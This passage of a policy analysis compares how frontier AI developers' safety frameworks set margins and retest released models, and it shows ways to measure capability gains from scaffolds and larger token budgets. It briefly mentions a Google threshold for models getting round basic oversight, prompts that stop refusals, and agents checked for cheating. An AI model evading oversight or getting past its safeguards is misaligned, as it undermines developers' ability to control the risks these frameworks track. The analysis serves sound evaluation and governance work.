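OpenAI explains that it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Frequent releases do mean frequent tests with up-to-date scaffolds, and, as with Anthropic, a low result for a new model also gives some reassurance about older ones.

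### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also covers smaller disasters, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new one.

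OpenAI again says that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but this time it promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It gives no size, unit or method for these margins. As an example from its own practice, it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had.

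This precaution places a real burden on OpenAI, because such a model needs the stronger safeguards. In effect, it lowers the threshold by the number of points the testers think they may have missed. Suppose again that a model scores 40 and the threshold is 60. If the testers think they may have missed 25 points of ability, they can't rule out 60 and will treat the model as over the threshold. If they think they missed 10 at most, OpenAI releases it with ordinary safeguards. The precaution therefore allows for next year's scaffolds only if the testers include the gains from them in that estimate. OpenAI's wording suggests they don't have to, since it concerns whether a model *had* reached a threshold, not whether it might do so later.

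OpenAI applied this precaution to a model called Astra. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and then required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. It continued testing, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

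OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so an older model could cross it with better tools. Astra is above the threshold, so its result doesn't show that older models are below it. OpenAI needs to show separately that each older model would remain below Critical with the best current scaffold.

Under the most useful provision of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company documents why it considers an approved model's risks acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A good condition would be specific. For example, the justification might lapse if anyone showed that the model could complete a certain kind of attack from start to finish without help. An outsider with a new scaffold could then check whether the condition had been met, but only if OpenAI had published it. OpenAI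 promises to publish details of its assessments but doesn't specify that they will include these conditions.

OpenAI sets out what happens next in a section about model reports. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training, new uses or integrations in its own systems, and a serious incident. A scaffold built by an outsider is not among them, but it could satisfy the general wording if it brought the model close to a threshold. This provision gives outsiders the best grounds in OpenAI's two documents for asking the company to reassess the model.

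OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. OpenAI may stop checking an older model this way once newer ones are more capable, even if many people still use it. It may also run lighter tests "from time to time", but doesn't have to, when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. A powerful new scaffold would be such a reason.

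OpenAI intends to revise the Preparedness Framework. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach, and on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Those practices mostly concern the training and internal testing of new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers misuse after release, but it explains the company's approach and does not update the policy. OpenAI's commitments are therefore still those in the texts of April 2025 and May 2026.

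### Google's first framework

Google DeepMind produced version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To detect in time when a model reaches one, it planned "early warning evaluations" that a model should pass some distance before it becomes dangerous. Google aimed to run them "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

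A footnote gives the size of the buffer. Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Anthropic's sixfold buffer left a factor of 1.5 in the worst case, but Google's interval between tests was as long as its buffer:

*distance left = 6 ÷ growth since the last test = 6 ÷ 6 = 1*

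A model that narrowly failed to trigger the tests could grow sixfold and reach the critical level before the next round, leaving no margin for gains from a better scaffold. Three months of progress between rounds could use up the margin in the same way. A test just before release would restore the full buffer, but that buffer covers only three months, and people may use the model for a year or more.

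The time limit was still a good idea. Unlike effective compute, it works for a model that hasn't changed, because a tester can wait three months and test again with the newest methods. Google applied the limit only to fine-tuning, but another footnote defined a model's capabilities to include those "resulting from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". This definition covers capabilities that a foreseeable scaffold would give the model, even if nobody has built the scaffold yet. It goes further than OpenAI's "presently-available", but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's exception for "surprising advances", because outsiders would have to know what Google had foreseen in order to apply it.

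Google described all of this as exploratory and planned to have it in place by early 2025. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take additional steps such as writing more precise tests.

### Google's current framework

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it was still the newest edition in late September. It includes neither the sixfold figure nor the three months. Google still refers to a "safety buffer" but doesn't give its size. It now sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment.

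When eliciting a model's capabilities, Google seeks to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute and other enhancements to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". This wording covers future systems and, unlike OpenAI's, mentions inference compute. It is somewhat narrower than the 2024 definition, because a scaffold can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for such increases on "completion of a post-training run", using the model's size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks. This schedule would not lead Google to retest after a post-release gain, because every step begins with a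 new version of the model and a post-release gain doesn't involve one.

Outside the schedule, Google reviews external evaluations and monitors its models on the market "as appropriate". It may also run the early warning tests more often, or move the alert thresholds, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is a better condition than OpenAI's "as needed" because it ties new tests to the reason for having a buffer. But Google gives neither the size of the buffer nor the normal frequency of the tests, so nobody outside the company can tell when the buffer has become inadequate. The alert thresholds are also supposed to give warning until the next assessment, but a model that Google never updates may never be assessed again.

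Google writes that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into its own tests, and concludes that the tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google. There, it may judge a model partly by how much the model speeds up Google's own work. That seems reasonable for now, but it measures only what Google's staff can do with the model today.

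"Capability improvements after the risk assessment" is the only explicit reference to later gains, and it appears in a list of factors that Google could consider when deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. This is an odd place for it because Google makes that decision only for models that have already reached one of its levels. Google deems the risk of other models acceptable without going through such a list, although a later gain could do more damage in those models because they have no special safeguards.

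Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and get round basic oversight. The new levels are meant to help Google notice less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026).

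A tracked level can serve as a partial margin, though that isn't its stated purpose. If the critical level is 60 and the tracked level is 45, a model that scores 50 already needs safeguards that Google considers proportionate, so some protection would be in place if the score later rose by 15 points. However, Google sets the two levels by the severity of the harm, so the gap between them might be wide or narrow. Google also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, the area in which Naptime showed how much a scaffold can add.

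Google promises "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk for models that reach the tracked level for evading oversight, but does not say how often. This is the closest it comes to a standing commitment to retest models. After release, it may update its safeguards in response to incidents and other information from the market. If a model at a critical level poses a material and unmitigated risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with governments, but does not commit to restricting or withdrawing the model.

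Google's reports on individual models may prove more informative than the framework. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outsiders need this kind of record of what the testers tried in order to judge a capability gain found later.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's December 2025 comparison also includes Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same title as OpenAI's policy. The 2025 editions are the relevant ones for models released that year. None of them contains a numerical margin.

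Meta's approach to elicitation resembles OpenAI's. Meta tests a model with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker could currently find. It also considers whether the model has abilities, such as automating AI research, that could make later enhancements easier. But it has no fixed schedule for retesting after release. This gap is more serious for Meta than for OpenAI because Meta has published the weights of many models.

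Microsoft made the clearest promise to retest. It committed to a first-stage assessment of the models under its policy at least every six months, to see how far fine-tuning, scaffolding and other enhancements had progressed. If the results are high enough, a deeper assessment follows. The schedule applies even if Microsoft hasn't changed the model, which matters because capabilities can improve after release without the developer changing the model. The tests' value depends on how much effort the testers put into the first stage, since a routine benchmark run with last year's scaffold would miss the improvement. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

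Amazon says its most demanding tests are a way to find the outer bounds of a model's dangerous capabilities, whereas OpenAI considers test results a lower bound. Amazon's view may explain why it promises to re-evaluate a released model only before a major update. If the tests had found the outer bounds, an unchanged model would not need retesting.

xAI took a different approach and put numbers on its models' behaviour. For example, it aims for a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model could do without them, so it leaves no distance for a capability gain to use up. xAI does say that it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

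### The promises compared

In the table, a policy names future elicitation if the developer refers to techniques that may appear or improve after a test.

| Policy | Margin stated? | Unit | Future elicitation named? | What triggers a retest | If a released model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Yes, sixfold | Effective compute | Yes | Fourfold growth, or three months | No new customers; review of existing uses |
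| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2026) | No number; only "surprising advances" should reach the threshold | None | Yes | Fourfold growth, or six months of new techniques | Interim safeguards, then withdrawal if they fall short |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No | None | Not required | No set retest; a risk report every three to six months | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | No | None | Yes, as a reason to treat results as a lower bound | A new or updated deployment; otherwise "as needed" | No specific rule |
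| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes, "appropriate" | None | Yes, in similar words | Grounds to think the risk decision is undermined; six-monthly check on top models | Updated report; no set restriction |
| Google 1.0 (2024) | Yes, sixfold or three months | Effective compute; time | Yes, if "reasonably foreseeable" | Sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Pause in further deployment, or extra steps, if safeguards are not ready |
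| Google 3.1 (2026) | Yes, but without a size | None | Yes, for "likely" systems | A materially stronger version; more often if the buffer seems inadequate | Safeguards may change; Google aims to inform governments of serious risks |
| Meta (2025) | No | None | Only indirectly | No fixed schedule | No specific rule |
| Microsoft (2025) | No | None | Yes | At least every six months | Pause if the risk cannot be mitigated |
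| Amazon (2025) | No | None | No | A major update | No specific rule |
| xAI (2025) | No | None | No | No fixed schedule | Temporary shutdown if catastrophe becomes materially likelier |

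## Checking that a gain is new and measuring its size

Suppose someone builds a scaffold around a released model, and the model then does something it failed to do in its developer's tests. The developer's safety margin may have been too small, the developer may have tested badly, or the person who built the scaffold may have changed something else too. To find out which, an evaluator can establish when the technique appeared, rule out other causes of the higher score, and compare the same model with and without the technique at a stated cost. The evaluator can then estimate how much of a safety margin the gain would use up.

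### Dating the technique

Whether a gain is new depends on when the developer tested the model. If the technique behind the gain was already public by then, or the developer's own staff were already using it, this suggests under-elicitation. Only a later technique can produce a post-release gain.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Davidson and colleagues review a technique called verification, in which a model writes a hundred answers to a problem and a second copy, trained to grade them, picks the best. Its inventors published it in October 2021, so a large gain from using it on GPT-4 would have been evidence about OpenAI's testing. LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions and reflects on the ones that failed, came out in October 2023, so a gain from using it on GPT-4 would have been a post-release gain.

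People could still argue about whether LATS was new, because it combines several earlier methods and borrows its search procedure from game-playing programs much older than GPT-4. It's usually fairest to date such a method from when its parts were combined, since nobody knew before then that they would work well together. But if any competent engineer would have tried the combination, the developer's testers should have tried it too. One way to settle the argument is to have a team build the best scaffold it can from what was public on the test date, then measure how far that scaffold falls short of the new one. The team would need people who hadn't seen the new scaffold, and they get harder to find as it becomes popular.

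Outsiders can look up when a technique became public, but not when a developer's staff began to use it. If the staff used a technique before the model's release but didn't test the model with it, and the technique became public only after release, outsiders would mistake the testing failure for a post-release gain. The developer could prevent this by publishing a dated list of the techniques its testers tried.

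A technique can also appear in the weeks between the tests and the launch. The margin in the EU's code has to cover improvements after the assessment, which would include this one, although a developer that heard of the technique in time could have rerun the tests.

### Ruling out other causes

Sometimes a score rises only because the original test was broken. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. The SecEval benchmark limits each answer to five tokens, but the service the auditors used to run GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below sixteen. The service therefore returned an error message for all 2,189 questions. The marking program searched these messages for the letters A to D, found a few that happened to match the right answers, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of sixteen tokens and no new technique,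 the model scored 81.4 percent.

A change in the model's weights can be just as misleading. In a 2024 experiment, METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The model completed about 5 percent of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and about 30 percent in the June 2023 version. METR then added its own prompts, tools and extra computation, which raised the June version's score to 38 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Anyone who compared only the lowest and highest scores would credit these additions with 33 points instead of eight. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model. A tester can keep the weights fixed by using a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4-0613, if the developer offers one.

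A scaffold may also bring in help from a different model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that various models wrote for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini. The small model improved somewhat with a scaffold it wrote itself, but it did best with scaffolds written by stronger models. Its weights never changed, so the gain is real for anyone with access to both models. But some of the skill comes from the stronger model, and an attacker with access to that model might use it directly.

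The same experiments show the danger of fitting a scaffold to the test. The tasks came from benchmarks about what people in a story know or believe, and the best scaffolds contained code for regularities in those benchmarks, such as whether a question calls for the most likely or the least likely answer. That code would be of little use elsewhere. METR guarded against this by dropping any test tasks that had been used while developing the agents. Test questions that leaked into a model's training data are less of a problem for measuring a gain, because they usually inflate the score both with and without the new technique.

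The tasks must also stay the same. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, often 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, reports results from the original tasks separately from those for the larger set that METR uses now. A model's horizon may differ between the two sets even if the model hasn't changed.

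Stopping a model from refusing can raise its score without changing its underlying ability. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses another 30. If a user finds a prompt that stops the refusals, and the model solves 15 of those 30, its score rises to 55. This is a serious failure of the safeguards, but developers are supposed to allow for it by testing a version that rarely refuses. An outsider should compare the new result with that version's score, because comparing it with the public model's score would overstate the gain.

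Gains from a larger token budget are the hardest to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could take it over a threshold. An attacker can buy such a gain, but letting a model work longer is not a new technique. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60, so cost doesn't justify stopping a single run at 2 million, though a full set of tests needs many runs.

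AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that capabilities too expensive for most people today may become affordable as the cost per token falls. Many more people could then use them, even if the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens stayed the same. A developer's margin should allow for that, so a judge should record when the token budget became affordable as well as when the technique appeared.

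### Comparing the same model at a stated cost

Once a judge has excluded the other causes, a new scaffold and a larger budget may still be mixed together. Four sets of runs can separate them. The scores here are invented:

| | 2 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scaffold | 20 | 32 |
| New scaffold | 26 | 45 |

If the developer tested at 2 million tokens, an outsider using a new scaffold and a larger budget could report a gain of 25 points, from 20 to 45. The developer's own scaffold would have gained 12 of those points at the larger budget. If the developer could have tested at that budget, those 12 points are under-elicitation and the other 13 are a post-release gain. At 2 million tokens the new scaffold adds only 6 points, so a claim about how much it adds means little unless it states the budget.

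Testers can measure results at a smaller budget without running the model again. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, recommends applying a lower limit to the record of a completed long run, counting a task as solved only if the model solved it before reaching that limit. This removes chance differences between two runs. The method works only if the original run was long enough. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, a low limit during the original run left almost nothing to compare, so its near-zero gain doesn't show that the model can't use a larger budget. A shortened record can also understate what an agent would have done under the lower limit, because an agent that knows its limit may hurry to submit something before the end.

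The size of a measured gain can depend entirely on the starting token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on software engineering tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25 percent. The findings are compatible because most of the improvement comes before 16 million tokens.

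METR (2026) is a good example of a fair comparison, and it found no gain. It tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, get better performance from those companies' models than METR's general-purpose scaffolds do. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's own simple loop, with 8 million tokens for each. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in a more complicated METR scaffold, with 16 million tokens for each. METR used plain GPT-5 rather than OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, which might have worked better in Codex, so that only the scaffold would differ.

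METR then read the records of tasks on which the commercial agents had done surprisingly badly, and corrected cases where the marking program had rejected right answers because of stray spaces. It also checked for cheating and quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, but the larger budget barely changed the result. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of them, about what chance would produce, and Codex did in 14.5 percent. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, so they may have advantages that a test without a human user doesn't capture.

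Without this kind of calculation, an apparent gain may be due to chance. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) observe in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that studies of agents for machine-learning engineering rarely repeat a run more than three times. The improvements reported in these studies can be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

### Compute-equivalent gain

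Nobody can subtract 13 points on a hacking test from a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Davidson and colleagues proposed a conversion in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. Ideally, a researcher would train a model with an amount of computation C, apply the technique, and record the new score. The researcher would then estimate C′, the amount of computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique:

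*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

If the model without the technique needs five times as much training computation to match the model with it, the gain is 5. The definition assumes that training wastes no computation at either size.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training computation divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain. On mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) beat one with 175 billion when it used verification, in which a trained grader scores candidate answers. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. Training the grader took about 0.05 percent as much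 computation as the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much as before, because the model had to write and grade a hundred candidates.

The estimate for LATS comes from programming exercises, on which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train either model, but GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much as GPT-3.5, which puts the gain above 10. LATS needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

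If no such pair of models exists, a researcher can fit a curve to the scores of models of different sizes and read off the computation that matches the improved score. One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is an improved form of verification, in which people check every step of the reasoning when they train the grader. This raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times as much computation scored 20 points higher without the improvement. If each multiplication of computation by the same factor adds the same number of points, the conversion is:

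*compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8*

Because the points are in the exponent, a small error in them changes the result a lot. If the larger model had scored only 16 points higher, the same improvement would have equaled a factor of 14.

Davidson and colleagues report in their summary that some enhancements improve performance as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 20 would, at less than 1 percent of the cost. That cost covers only the computation for further training. It excludes the extra cost of each answer and human labour, such as labelling 800,000 steps for the step-by-step grader. The gains were measured on tests that suit each technique, and inventors tend to publish results that favour their own techniques.

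The range is also an estimate based on techniques and models from 2023 and earlier. Chain-of-thought prompting, or telling a model to reason step by step, had a gain of about 9 on some tests with Google's PaLM models. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models on eight other tests, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. The eighth gave a meaningless figure because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. They attribute the lower figures partly to the different tests and partly to Google undertraining its largest PaLM model, which had made extra computation look less useful than it was.

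### Newer estimates

METR's experiment allows a rough check, although METR didn't convert its results into training computation. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised scores on METR's tasks by about 26 points, roughly as much as OpenAI's training of GPT-4 to follow instructions. METR's improvements to the agent added 8 points. If GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 Turbo, those 8 points are equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of about 2, since 10^(8 ÷ 26) ≈ 2. The 8 points may be due to chance, so the true factor could be 1, which would mean no gain.

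METR said its results allow only "very approximate estimates" of what more elicitation would achieve. It may have overstated the effect by choosing tasks that were about as hard as its best agents could handle, but it also thought that a team with access to the model's weights could do significantly better.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 how much models gain from being trained to reason at length before answering. It compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of a factor of about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. For a similar pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with 10 in the middle. These are not post-release gains, because the developers changed the weights. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training from that of longer thinking,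 and it found that they contributed about equally. Since the two factors multiply, a total of 10 would mean that longer thinking on unchanged weights contributes a factor of about 3, using 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at how far longer answers can replace training. On the same science test, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match what larger models did with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. The paper gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times, so the published figures don't quite agree. Longer answers can replace only some training, because scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

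Either figure can still be applied to Anthropic's old buffer. If the exchange rate holds for smaller changes, a user could match a 1.5-fold increase in training computation by using less than twice as many tokens, and a sixfold increase by using 8 to 12 times as many. Token use ordinarily varies this much between users.

### What different gains do to a sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy stated both its buffer and its testing interval in effective compute, so the two can be compared directly. A model that just missed the trigger had the full buffer, a factor of 6, right after the test. Right before the next test, after a fourfold increase in effective compute, it had 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 left. A released model stays at the point in this interval where its training ended. The table shows how a later gain would affect a model at each end of the interval. The gains of 5 and 20 are the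 ends of Davidson and colleagues' range, and 1.3 is close to their lowest figures for chain-of-thought prompting on newer models.

| Later gain | Model finished just after a test (6 left) | Model finished just before the next test (1.5 left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Below the threshold, with 4.6 left | Below the threshold, with 1.15 left |
| 5 | Below the threshold, with 1.2 left | Over the threshold by a factor of 3.3 |
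| 20 | Over the threshold by a factor of 3.3 | Over the threshold by a factor of 13 |

The buffer covers a single small gain at any time, but in the worst case two 1.3-fold gains would exceed it if their effects multiply, since the total would be about 1.7-fold. A fivefold gain stays within the buffer only for a model finished soon after a test, and a twentyfold gain exceeds it even then.

Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies frequently find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Many of these are improvements to training, which can't help a model that is already finished. But if techniques for improving released models produce gains of similar sizes, the occasional large one would exceed even the full buffer.

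The table assumes that the testers missed nothing. If they underestimated the model by a factor of 1.5, a model finished just after a test would have only a factor of 4 left, and the fivefold gain would take it over the threshold. The table also assumes that the model came as close as possible to triggering the test. A model a further factor of 10 below the trigger at its last test would have a factor of 60 left just afterwards and 15 just before the next test. It would stay below the threshold after a fivefold gain at any time, but after a twentyfold gain only if its effective compute had grown less than threefold since the last test.

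### Where the conversion fails

A buffer in effective compute treats capability as one quantity, but most techniques help with only some tasks. Toolformer, the small model with access to a calculator and a search engine, had a more than 20-fold gain in effective compute on tests of facts and mathematics but did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. A 20-fold gain in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in biology.

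A very high figure may also mean that extra training does little for the task. Davidson and colleagues' fitted curve gave one combination of techniques a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, which they considered implausible. The calculation is meaningless for many agents, because a model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, however much computation went into its training. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead.

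It is also not safe to multiply the gains from separate techniques. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode used six techniques whose combined gain was a factor of about 6. Some of them lowered the score when the researchers added them, while one raised it from 6.8 to 10.6 percent. If all six had contributed equally, each would have given a factor of about 1.35.

The size of the model also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain of a training method as a function of the computation used, so a single figure applies only to one amount of computation. The same caution applies to enhancements, and most published figures come from models far smaller than current ones.

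Prompts and scaffolds may now add less, because developers train models to reason and use tools without them. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), step-by-step prompting added 5 points for each of two older models but only 2 for GPT-5, partly because GPT-5 already scored 97 percent. On a larger set of 1,317 problems, the same prompt still substantially reduced GPT-5's errors, from 79 to 48. GPT-5 did worse with a more elaborate prompt, which had helped the older models most, than with the simple one.

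The evidence on scaffolds is stronger. Brilliantov and colleagues compared a plain coding agent with four elaborate systems on machine-learning problems, giving each the same model, the same hardware and 24 hours. The plain agent did at least as well with every frontier model they tried. An elaborate system did better only with a smaller model, and that difference may have been due to chance. They also cite a study of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds that found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same. But letting the model run code and see the results, as even the plain agent did, made a very large difference, which a developer would have missed by testing the model only through a chat window.

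Gains from larger budgets show the opposite trend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often improve results by paying for more computation. AISI's measurements support this. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best current models complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones. An estimate from 2023 may therefore overstate the gain from a new scaffold and understate the gain from a larger budget.

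Developers write their thresholds in words, so even a perfect estimate of a gain's size would not show how close a model is to crossing one. To say that a model is a factor of 6 away from helping a novice make a weapon, a developer would need to know how that ability grows with training computation, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that pass a popular benchmark's automatic checks. A new scaffold could therefore add many passes without adding as many usable fixes. For a weapons threshold, the nearest equivalent to asking the maintainers is to repeat the trials in which novices attempt the work, using the new scaffold.

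## What outsiders have got from released models

Outsiders have raised the scores of released models without changing the weights, in one case by more than 50 points. Others have built elaborate software, called a scaffold, around a model and measured no improvement. The clearest evidence is from mathematics and puzzles, because new problems appear regularly and testers can run the same model with and without the added technique. Hacking results matter more for safety frameworks, which have thresholds for cyberattacks, but several of these results combine a better scaffold with a different model or more attempts, which makes the scaffold's own effect hard to isolate.

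### Mathematics and puzzles

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested three released models on that year's problems. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, came out before the contest, so they could not have been trained on its problems.

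Their method uses only prompts and gives the models no code, web search or other tools. The model writes a proof, then gets another turn to improve it. Huang and Yang then prompt the same model to act as a strict grader, which lists every flaw without fixing any and separates errors that break the proof from steps that need more justification. The model revises its proof using this list, and the cycle repeats. They accepted a proof only if it passed the grader five times.

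With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems, which Huang and Yang count as about 86 percent. Their baseline came from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. Gemini scored 31.6 percent when MathArena had it write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. Grok-4 and GPT-5, with baselines of 21.4 and 38.1 percent, also solved five problems each with the method.

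Some of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always reached that limit on its first try at a proof. Each further request let it use up to 32,768 more. But the baseline also used a lot of computation, since it involved 32 attempts, so using extra computation for separate attempts would not have been enough to produce the gain.

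MathArena also tested the method on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 percent without the method and 94.5 percent with it, which moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants. This is better evidence than the Olympiad result, because an independent group ran the test on problems that nobody could have tuned the prompts for.

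This is probably a true post-release gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it's unclear how new the method was. Huang and Yang had been using their grading prompt since well before the Olympiad, and other researchers had already published methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work. Gains from the same method don't count as post-release for GPT-5, because OpenAI released it in August 2025, after the method became public in July, so its testers could have used the method.

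*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports a similar success in physics. The exam was about eight months old by then, so it is harder to rule out that a model had already seen the solutions.

The startup Poetiq built a scaffold that has a model repeatedly refine its solutions, and used it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified that the scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

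The cost rose about 38-fold, which could explain some of those 23 points. A rough comparison is Deep Think, Google's own costlier reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 45 percent at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq scored higher for less than half the price, so the way the scaffold used the computation must have mattered as well as the amount.

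Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so by date of publication they count as a post-release gain. But Poetiq had presumably built most of the scaffold for earlier models, and ARC Prize describes similar methods that contestants developed the same year, so Google's testers might have found something like it before release. Poetiq also reported about the same accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per puzzle. That model scores 37.6 percent by itself, at $2.20 per puzzle, but Anthropic released it a few days after Poetiq's announcement, so the improvement doesn't count as a post-release gain.

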